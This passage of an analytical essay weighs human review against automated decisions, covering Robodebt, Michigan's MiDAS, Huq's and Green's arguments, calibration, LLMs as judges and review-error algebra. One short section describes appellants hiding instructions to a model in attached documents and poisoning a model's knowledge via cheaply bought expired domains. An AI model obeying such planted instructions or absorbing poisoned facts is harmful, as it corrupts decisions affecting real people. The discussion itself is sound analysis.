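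This is a good reply about hiring, though it does little for someone the shared model misjudges every time. It doesn't apply to closed accounts, because a platform has no fixed number of accounts, so banning an innocent user doesn't open a place for anyone else. If several platforms adopted the same fraud model, its mistakes would increase the number of people shut out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this happens whenever each organisation applies a fixed threshold.

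The same arithmetic applies to appeals within one organisation. If the software wrongly closes 10 per cent of the innocent accounts it checks, and an independent reviewer with the same error rate reviews every closure, 1 per cent stay closed. If the same software rechecks the same information, all 10 per cent stay closed. The reviewer helps by making different mistakes from the software, even if the reviewer is no more accurate. A different model could also help, but the findings on correlated errors suggest that it would help less than people might expect from a separate brand. Creel and Hellman would rather break up the pattern of repeated errors by adding some randomness to the algorithms. This argument therefore supports using varied decision-makers, and it supports including people only if they reach their own view before seeing the machine's.

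### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is a standard example of the dangers of removing people from decisions. According to Mortgage Business, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It relied on "income averaging", which divided a person's earnings over a long period equally between fortnights, although entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight.

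Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging spreads that income across the year's 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, including the 13 when the person earned nothing, so an honest claim looks like an overpayment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the method produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

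An official working by hand would have calculated the same false debt. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that numerous decisions at the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging, yet the government kept the scheme going. Tribunal members could cancel the debt under appeal but could not stop the agency from using the same method to calculate others. Some recipients never reached the tribunal because disability, disadvantage or distress kept them from answering the letters.

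The lack of a human decision-maker therefore explains rather little. The main causes were an unlawful rule and an appeal system whose results didn't change that rule. Automation probably made the harm much larger because each false debt took little work to raise. Requiring evidence of someone's actual fortnightly pay would have prevented most of the harm, and software can apply that requirement as well as a clerk can. There was also no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, since anyone could have predicted what averaging would do. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), so there were plenty of people to question, but this happened years too late.

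### MiDAS

The absence of a human decision-maker matters more in Michigan's case. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, when the state introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS. The system began deciding unemployment fraud cases automatically in October 2013. Bridge Michigan says it was designed to operate without human oversight. By August 2015, it had produced about 50,000 fraud findings.

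InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that Michigan acknowledged a 93 per cent error rate among fraud findings that no human had reviewed. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies that rate to all cases. The narrower reading fits better with the roughly 20,000 findings the state had confirmed as false by then, although its review was unfinished. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations, but Michigan Public (2022) notes that not everyone wrongly accused could claim a share.

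A person required to approve each accusation might well have prevented many of these errors. Fraud depends on what a claimant knew and intended, which a phone call can reveal but a mismatch between two records can't. The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove this, though, without a comparable figure for findings that people reviewed. MiDAS also produced more than 2,000 findings a month, and hurried staff might have approved most of them.

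Appeals worked well for the people who made them. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Proper notice, and a ban on collecting money until they had a chance to reply, would have protected many of them even if no one had reviewed the original accusation.

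## The view that the more accurate decider should decide

Michigan used software whose unreviewed fraud findings were wrong 93 per cent of the time, and few people would defend that. Those who hold the third view would judge staff by their error rate too. They think an organisation should let the software decide if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

### The case for machine decisions

In the earlier example, Meta's software wrongly closed one account in a hundred and its reviewers three. Across a million accounts, reserving the decision for people would cost another 20,000 users their accounts, and it would be strange to tell them that Meta had done this out of respect for them. (Meta does claim lower error rates for its newer AI systems.)

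Software is also cheap and fast, which can help the people affected by its decisions as well as the organisation using it. An organisation that can reconsider a case for a few cents has less reason to limit appeals, and a shop owner whose account is suspended loses less business if the answer comes in minutes.

Machines may also treat similar cases more consistently. Psychologists call variation between decisions "noise" when nothing in the cases explains it, as when two managers score the same application differently. Sentencing in American federal courts is a well-documented example. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. One study that Huq cites found that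 a defendant could get six more months in prison just for being assigned a harsh judge.

A model's decisions are also easier to check than a manager's. The organisation can keep everything the model received and returned, and rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's age, to see whether the result changes. This test is less reliable with a manager, who would remember the first version of the case.

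### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Huq writes about governments that use machine learning to make predictions from past data, though much of the argument also applies to companies. People choose the data and the target for every such system, so a right to some human involvement would be too easy to satisfy. Huq therefore takes a right to a human decision to mean a right to have a person consider the case after the machine has classified someone. Huq then looks for something that could justify this right.

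Huq argues that accuracy doesn't justify keeping final decisions with people. The law promises a procedure that keeps mistakes to an acceptable level, not a correct decision every time, and machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. Huq cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that letting a model decide which people accused of domestic violence to release could cut the share who offend again from 20 to 10 per cent.

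Huq doesn't think dignity justifies a right to a human decision either, since a hurried official may humiliate people more than a machine would. Mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

Huq gives more space to the point that people have information about themselves that the machine lacks. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a reviewer who corrects errors like this one will also reverse some correct decisions, and that the people who appeal may be the richest or best informed rather than those harmed by the machine's mistakes. In an essay for Psyche, Huq imagines wealthy parents winning appeals against low grades that their children deserved.

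Appeals could increase the total number of errors, as the earlier example of 10,000 closed accounts shows. Appeals there corrected 90 of the 500 wrongful closures. If one in five of the 9,500 rule-breakers also appeals, and the reviewer believes one in ten of those who do, the reviewer restores 190 accounts that should have stayed closed. The total number of errors then rises from 500 to 600.

But adding up these errors treats both kinds as equally bad. The appeals still do more good than harm if wrongly closing an account is more than about twice as bad as wrongly restoring one (190 ÷ 90 ≈ 2.1). Wrongful closure seems likely to be that much worse when someone's livelihood depends on the account and the usual violation is minor, and less likely when the rule-breakers are defrauding pensioners. So someone has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters before anyone can say which decider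 is more accurate.

Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant, because many rules, such as an income limit, depend on only certain facts. If the machine does lack a relevant fact, Huq thinks the agency should add it for everyone instead of correcting decisions one at a time. That would clearly be better, but an agency often learns from a complaint that a fact is missing, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose a faulty system.

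Huq also finds two other arguments for a right to a human decision unconvincing. The first is that machines give no reasons and treat people as members of groups. Huq replies that the designers' reasons are already built into the software, and that officials generalise from groups too. The second is that machine decisions concentrate power in large institutions. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals exercising the right one by one could do much about it.

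Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the usual industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either people or machines.

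It is less clear what Taylor would get. Huq thinks the main question is whether a flawed system classified her, and one mistake doesn't prove that the system is flawed. This seems too harsh, because an agency could let her submit the correct record and rerun the decision, which would not require a human judge.

### What calibration measures

Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly than Huq does. They call a model calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a model gives 500 suspicious accounts a 0.8 probability of fraud and another 500 a 0.2 probability. If 400 accounts in the first group and 100 in the second turn out to be fraudulent, the model is calibrated. A company that closes every account in the first group will still close 100 innocent ones.

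Besides being calibrated, a good model has to separate the fraudulent accounts from the innocent ones. Half of these accounts are fraudulent, so a model that gave every account a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which to close.

### Statistical prediction before language models

The psychologist Paul Meehl presented evidence in 1954, long before current AI, that formulas can outperform professionals. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared predictions about health or behaviour by professionals, such as doctors and psychologists, with predictions from a formula or table. The mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals' predictions were substantially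 better in 6 to 16 per cent.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions for about 750,000 defendants in New York City and trained a model to predict who would miss a court date if released. In their simulations, following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42 per cent without more missed dates.

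Both results concern predictions that later events prove right or wrong. But deciding an appeal against a suspension usually means applying a rule to disputed facts and arguments, which software could hardly attempt until recently.

### Language models as judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that an earlier experiment had put to 61 American federal judges. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. Under Nebraska law she would receive $750,000 for pain and similar harms, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

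In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, where courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. In others it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic.

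GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that could not reason at length before answering, and the difference was slight.

An earlier experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on a war crimes appeal. When precedent favoured upholding a sympathetic defendant's conviction, the model upheld it in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Sympathy swayed the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be the real ones either, as Posner pointed out in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Rerunning the case with a different defendant is a better test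 of what drove the decision than reading the reasons, and it is far easier to do with a model.

Other researchers find that models are more consistent than people. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions and found much less noise in the models' answers. But consistency depends on the model and the question. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study in which models of GPT-4o's generation often changed their answers to the same legal question, in some cases on up to half the questions. GPT-5's perfect record comes from only eight versions of one dispute.

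Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone outside the courts settle their dispute, offers a test with real cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles two-party construction disputes argued only on documents, and both parties have to opt in. According to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the system reviews the submissions, extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. The parties can check that it has represented their claims accurately. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and, as the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) notes, can amend it before signing.

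The human arbitrator therefore makes the final decision, but starts from the machine's answer and decides whether to approve it. There may be a legal reason to keep a human in this role. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a commentator who questions whether an award would be enforceable under American arbitration law without a human's sign-off.

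In an information sheet published before the tool's launch, the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised cost savings of more than 35 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026. The advertised figures therefore can't describe completed awards, and they don't measure whether the awards will be right.

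### When there is no agreed right answer

The judges' mistakes in the car accident case were less random than they first appear. Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Many lawyers believe that judges should sometimes bend the law to do justice, and South Dakota's standard arguably allowed them to. If so, the experiment counted some defensible decisions as errors.

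Posner notes that law students also followed precedent more closely than the judges did in the war crimes experiment, and asks whether anyone would want students as judges. Katz and Zamir found a similar rigidity in models, which largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. People tended to balance the two. An organisation that hands appeals to such a model has to choose between strictness and fairness in advance, whereas a human reviewer might have weighed them case by case. Newer models may balance them better, but someone would still have to define the right balance before it could be measured.

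*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. Nobody knows the correct sentences, so the study uses the judges' average as a benchmark. The models came closer to that average than the judges did. But this benchmark treats a judge's justified departure from the average as an error, and it can't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

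Organisations may substitute something they can measure for what they want, and end up making a different decision. An employer who wants good colleagues might train a model to find people who stay for two years. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Language models can read references and appeal letters, which weakens the objection, but the employer still needs a way to tell whether the model chose well.

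Defenders can reply that many appeals do have a right answer. Camille Hanson either committed fraud or didn't, and either Athenia Rodney or a hacker broke the rules on her accounts. Where reasonable people disagree, a human reviewer can't know the right answer either, and it still seems unfair for the result to depend on which reviewer gets the case.

These are good replies, but Huq does not extend the argument that far. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and the article predates models that can discuss ethical questions. Posner wants people to make the close calls for a different reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This reason concerns accountability, so it would still apply if models improved.

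### Outcomes nobody sees

Even when there is a right answer, the organisation may never learn it. A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. If its model wrongly rejects everyone who has recently moved house, none of them will get a loan and show the mistake by repaying it, so the model can still look very accurate on the cases the bank can check.

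Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem because they couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, although their cases are similar. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release they knew, and worked out which of them the model would have jailed to match a stricter judge's rate. They could then compare the model's results with the stricter judge's.

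A company can also accept a small random sample of the people its model would reject, and see how they turn out. Employers can randomise the method of assessment, as a field experiment on AI job interviews did. Experiments like these work less well for account closures, because a platform can't reasonably leave suspected child abusers' accounts open. It has to investigate a sample of closures thoroughly instead, and treat the investigators' findings as the right answer.

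### Errors concentrated in one group

Software that makes fewer mistakes than people on average can still be very unfair to a minority of users. Suppose software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and people are wrong in 3 per cent, whatever language the user writes in. The software might be wrong 1 per cent of the time for the 95 per cent of users who write in a common language, and 21 per cent of the time for everyone else (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%). The minority would then be seven times as likely to suffer a mistake from the software as from a person.

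Huq replies that returning to human decisions doesn't fix this kind of inequality, because people can distribute their errors just as unfairly and make more of them. That may often be true, but it isn't in this example. Defenders of accuracy would do better to apply their own principle to each group and send the minority's cases to people until the software improves.

Checking calibration within each group won't always reveal unequal errors. Suppose group A is the 1,000 suspicious accounts from the calibration example, and the same model scores group B, another 1,000 accounts in which fraud is less common.

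| | Score 0.8, account closed | Score 0.2, account left open |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 accounts, 100 innocent | 500 accounts, 400 innocent |
| Group B | 100 accounts, 20 innocent | 900 accounts, 720 innocent |

A score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups, so the model is calibrated for each. Yet an innocent person in group A has a 20 per cent chance of losing their account (100 out of 500), compared with less than 3 per cent in group B (20 out of 740). Huq notes that the common measures of unequal false positives generally can't all be equalised at once. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, although they seldom record scores that would show it.

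### Trying to fool the model

People also have an incentive to manipulate whatever judges them. Someone appealing against a ban could hide instructions to the model in an attached document, or copy the wording of an appeal that succeeded. Outsiders might even tamper with what a model learns. Harvard Law School reports that, according to one speaker, research by Google scientists showed that someone could plant a false fact that later appears in a model's output by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

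Human reviewers believe false stories too, as Huq's undeserving appellants show, and an organisation can try thousands of known tricks on a model before using it. But a trick that works on one copy of a model can spread to the rest, and last month's error rate may then be a poor guide to this month's decisions. People in the organisation need to keep investigating random samples of decisions, including successful appeals, because nobody who benefits from a mistake will complain about it.

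## The view that human sign-off protects little, and the experiments on it

People who hold the fourth view doubt that human reviewers would have caught many of Michigan's false fraud findings. They also think having a reviewer makes everyone else worry less about the machine.

### Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others tell officials to depart from the software's advice when they see fit. The strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks none of the three approaches reliably protects people.

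An agency can easily get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the software recommends, at least if courts read the restriction literally. Discretion gives officials more power, but they often use it badly. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, but they frequently do so to jail people the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

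Policies on meaningful human involvement typically call for reviewers to have the authority to override the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. The judges already had the authority to override it. Explanations of the software's output don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias makes it hard to weigh the information independently, and this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the software.

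Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering a needless test because the software suggested it. People can also ignore good advice, often after seeing a machine fail, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that research on automation bias mostly concerns questions a person could in principle answer, such as what is wrong with an engine, while research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to make automation bias worse, while having to justify decisions to others reduces it.

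Green sees a deeper problem in how organisations assign the work. An agency usually adopts software because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot the software's mistakes. This can still make sense, because a reviewer who is less accurate overall may have information the software lacks, such as that two claimants share a name. But the agency needs some reason to think its reviewers have such information and will use it.

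### A reviewer to blame

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes bad software seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld a man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they can't change any sentence, and that if they can, the court's doubts about their accuracy still apply.

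A reviewer also gives the organisation someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that term for people who bear responsibility for an automated system's failure though they had little control over it. EPIC, a network of ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and leaves the operator to take the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Airline pilots are an example, because they are legally responsible for the plane even while software is flying it, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, adds the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

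Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible, which seems right. A content moderator who has a few seconds to confirm each ban is in much the same position as the detective.

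### What the sceptics want instead

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) think policymakers too often respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining people and machines may bring the weaknesses of both, rather than the combined strengths that such lists lead people to expect. They want regulators to decide what the person is there to do, then regulate the human and the machine as one system, using what engineers know about how people work with machines. A regulator might, for example, limit how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

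Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm for a serious decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, an agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide with little or no human involvement. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have only people decide. In mixed cases, Green would also have people decide alone, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

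The agency would run those experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system. It would publish the results, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. A company has no electorate to consult, but it could test its reviewers and publish the results.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who can meet it. But human decisions remain the default in mixed cases without having to pass any test, even though research on statistical prediction suggests that people working alone often do worse than statistical methods. An agency should probably also test its staff without the algorithm, which it needs to do anyway to find out whether the algorithm helps.

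*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on the person operating the system, and that it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. An excellent reviewer who never contacts the account holder would satisfy Green's test but not this one.

### Two experiments with biased hiring advice

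The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained "generic" models to predict the results from information that included gender and nationality, and "fair" models that left those two out.

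They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals 12 pairs of these applicants and asked them to choose one from each. About a third had advice from a fair model, a third from a generic one, and the rest had none. The professionals earned more if they hired someone who had done more sums, or lent to someone who had repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

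The professionals followed both models about equally, but not closely. Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than people who received no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

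Even so, the advice changed who the professionals chose. Working alone, they favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic model, which favoured men. The fair model did not remove their own preferences about nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". Reviewers can evidently reject much of a model's advice and still pass on its bias, because they don't specifically reject the biased part.

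Participants in an American experiment followed the advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), collected 1,526 usable decisions from 528 people online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias.

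Participants given no advice or balanced advice favoured neither group. When the advice for a high-status job recommended only candidates from one group, participants favoured that group about 90 per cent of the time. When the bias was milder, their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Even participants who thought the advice was poor changed their choices substantially in some conditions. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status seemed to select candidates who went against the stereotype 13 per cent more often as a result, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

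These participants weren't recruiters, and their pay didn't depend on their choices. Since the four serious candidates were about equally good, following the machine's recommendation was also a reasonable way to break a tie. No single shortlist was wrong, and the discrimination showed only across many of them. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing it, whereas someone who audits the overall results could find it quickly. Experiments that compare the fairness of human, machine and combined decisions are still scarce (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), so the difference between 55 and 90 per cent deserves little weight.

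### Call workers who caught wrong scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating one. The county later found that a glitch had made some of the scores wrong.

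De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right about many of these, because social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

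The researchers suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call, could open the records the software had used to calculate the score, and had time to do so. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, so workers who start later may rely on it more. The data can't show which of these mattered most.

The success was partial, since more than half of the mistaken mandatory flags still led to an investigation. Most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones, which made them harder to spot but also less harmful. Green acknowledges this study as an exception to the general pattern, but it seems more useful as a description of the conditions under which review can work.

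### Whether people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

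The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the human made performance worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

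Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, but newer systems show a similar pattern. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it covered 420 papers. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The results vary widely, and many come from tasks such as writing, so these averages don't show whether a given company should have people review account closures.

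People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. This was a correlation, but it is consistent with the hotline example, where workers contributed what they had heard on the call. A platform could let software decide whether a post broke a rule and ask a person to find out whether the account holder or a hacker had posted it.

### When review reduces errors

A little algebra shows how the machine's error rate and the reviewer's judgement interact. Suppose that each case has two possible results, so that reversing a wrong one makes it right. The machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer reverses a share *f* of the wrong results and a share *b* of the right ones. Review therefore removes *ef* errors and adds (1 − *e*)*b* new ones. It reduces the total only if *ef* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*, or

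*f*/*b* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The left side measures how well the reviewer tells wrong results from right ones, and the right side is the number of right results for every wrong one. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the right side is 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one.

Suppose a reviewer reverses 40 per cent of wrong results and only 4 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 10. In 1,000 cases, this happens:

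| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 28 | 208 |

This reviewer does harm when the machine is wrong less than about 9 per cent of the time and helps when it is wrong more often. A reviewer who reversed the same share of right results as of wrong ones would help only if the machine were wrong more than half the time.

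The same condition explains the results for the birds and the hotel reviews. The machine was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks, so people needed a ratio above 2.7 (73 ÷ 27). They must have exceeded that with the birds but not with the reviews. To raise accuracy on the birds from 73 to 90 per cent, they had to correct at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

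Better software makes the condition harder to meet. When the software's error rate is 1 per cent, the reviewer needs a ratio above 99. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so *f* may fall as the required ratio rises. If an organisation keeps the same reviewers while its software improves, they could therefore begin to add more errors than they correct.

An organisation should not assume that its software has become good enough to run without human review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends a minimum number of audits before review stops. If the organisation can accept an error rate of *q*, it needs about 3/*q* consecutive audits without a mistake, because a system with that error rate would pass that many in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. For an acceptable rate of 1 per cent, it needs around 300.

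The condition shows only whether review improves on the machine alone, which may be a very low standard. If Detroit's system was wrong in 960 of every 1,000 cases, almost any reviewer would have reduced the errors. The reviewer in the table would still have left 578 of the 960 errors, so Green's answer, not to use the system, is clearly better.

### Why appeals are a better place for people

The machine's error rate should be higher among appealed decisions than among all its decisions, because people who broke no rule have more reason to object. If 30 per cent of appellants are right, the reviewer in the table cuts the errors in 1,000 appeals from 300 to 208. If the same reviewer checked all closures by software with a 5 per cent error rate, errors would rise from 50 to 68 per 1,000. Reviewing only appeals also concentrates the reviewer's time on fewer cases.

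This works only if mistakes are more common among appeals than among all closures. For their share to rise from 5 per cent to 30, people with a wrongful closure would have to be about eight times as likely to appeal as people with a deserved one. In the earlier example of 10,000 closed accounts, one in five of each group appealed, so 5 per cent of the appeals were justified, the same as the share of wrongful closures overall. Appeals increased the total number of errors because the reviewer had a ratio of 9 (90 per cent to 10), well below the 19 required. They would have reduced the total if people with a wrongful closure had been a little over twice as likely to appeal as the others.

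How often the innocent appeal depends partly on the organisation. A platform that tells people what they did wrong and asks for specific evidence gives an innocent user more to say, and may discourage a fraudster who has nothing to send. One that hides the appeal form mostly hears from people who are persistent or well advised. (Reversal rates differ a great deal between real platforms, partly for such reasons.)

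As in the earlier example, one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. If leaving an innocent person's account closed is *k* times as bad as restoring a guilty person's, reviewing closures does more good than harm if

*f*/*b* > (1 − *e*)/(*ke*).

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the reviewer in the table correctly restores 20 accounts and wrongly restores 38. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful closure is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful restoration. Among the appeals with a 30 per cent error rate, the reviewer correctly restores 120 accounts and wrongly restores 28, so review is worthwhile unless a wrongful restoration is more than 4.3 times as bad as a wrongful closure.

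An organisation that reviews only closures will also never correct the mistake of leaving a harmful account open. Someone else has to report those accounts, as the threatened journalist did when she complained to people at Meta. And some people whose accounts were wrongly closed won't appeal, so the software's error rate still matters most to them.

### What makes reviewers better

An organisation can improve *f*/*b* by changing how reviewers work. Research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), found that asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance. But people like and trust such designs less, so a company that asks its reviewers which design they prefer may well choose the worse one. The extra step also takes time, so it is more practical for appeals than for every decision.

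Reviewers need enough time to investigate, and disagreeing shouldn't take much more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Moderators will probably confirm more bans if they can confirm one with a single click but must write a justification to reverse it.

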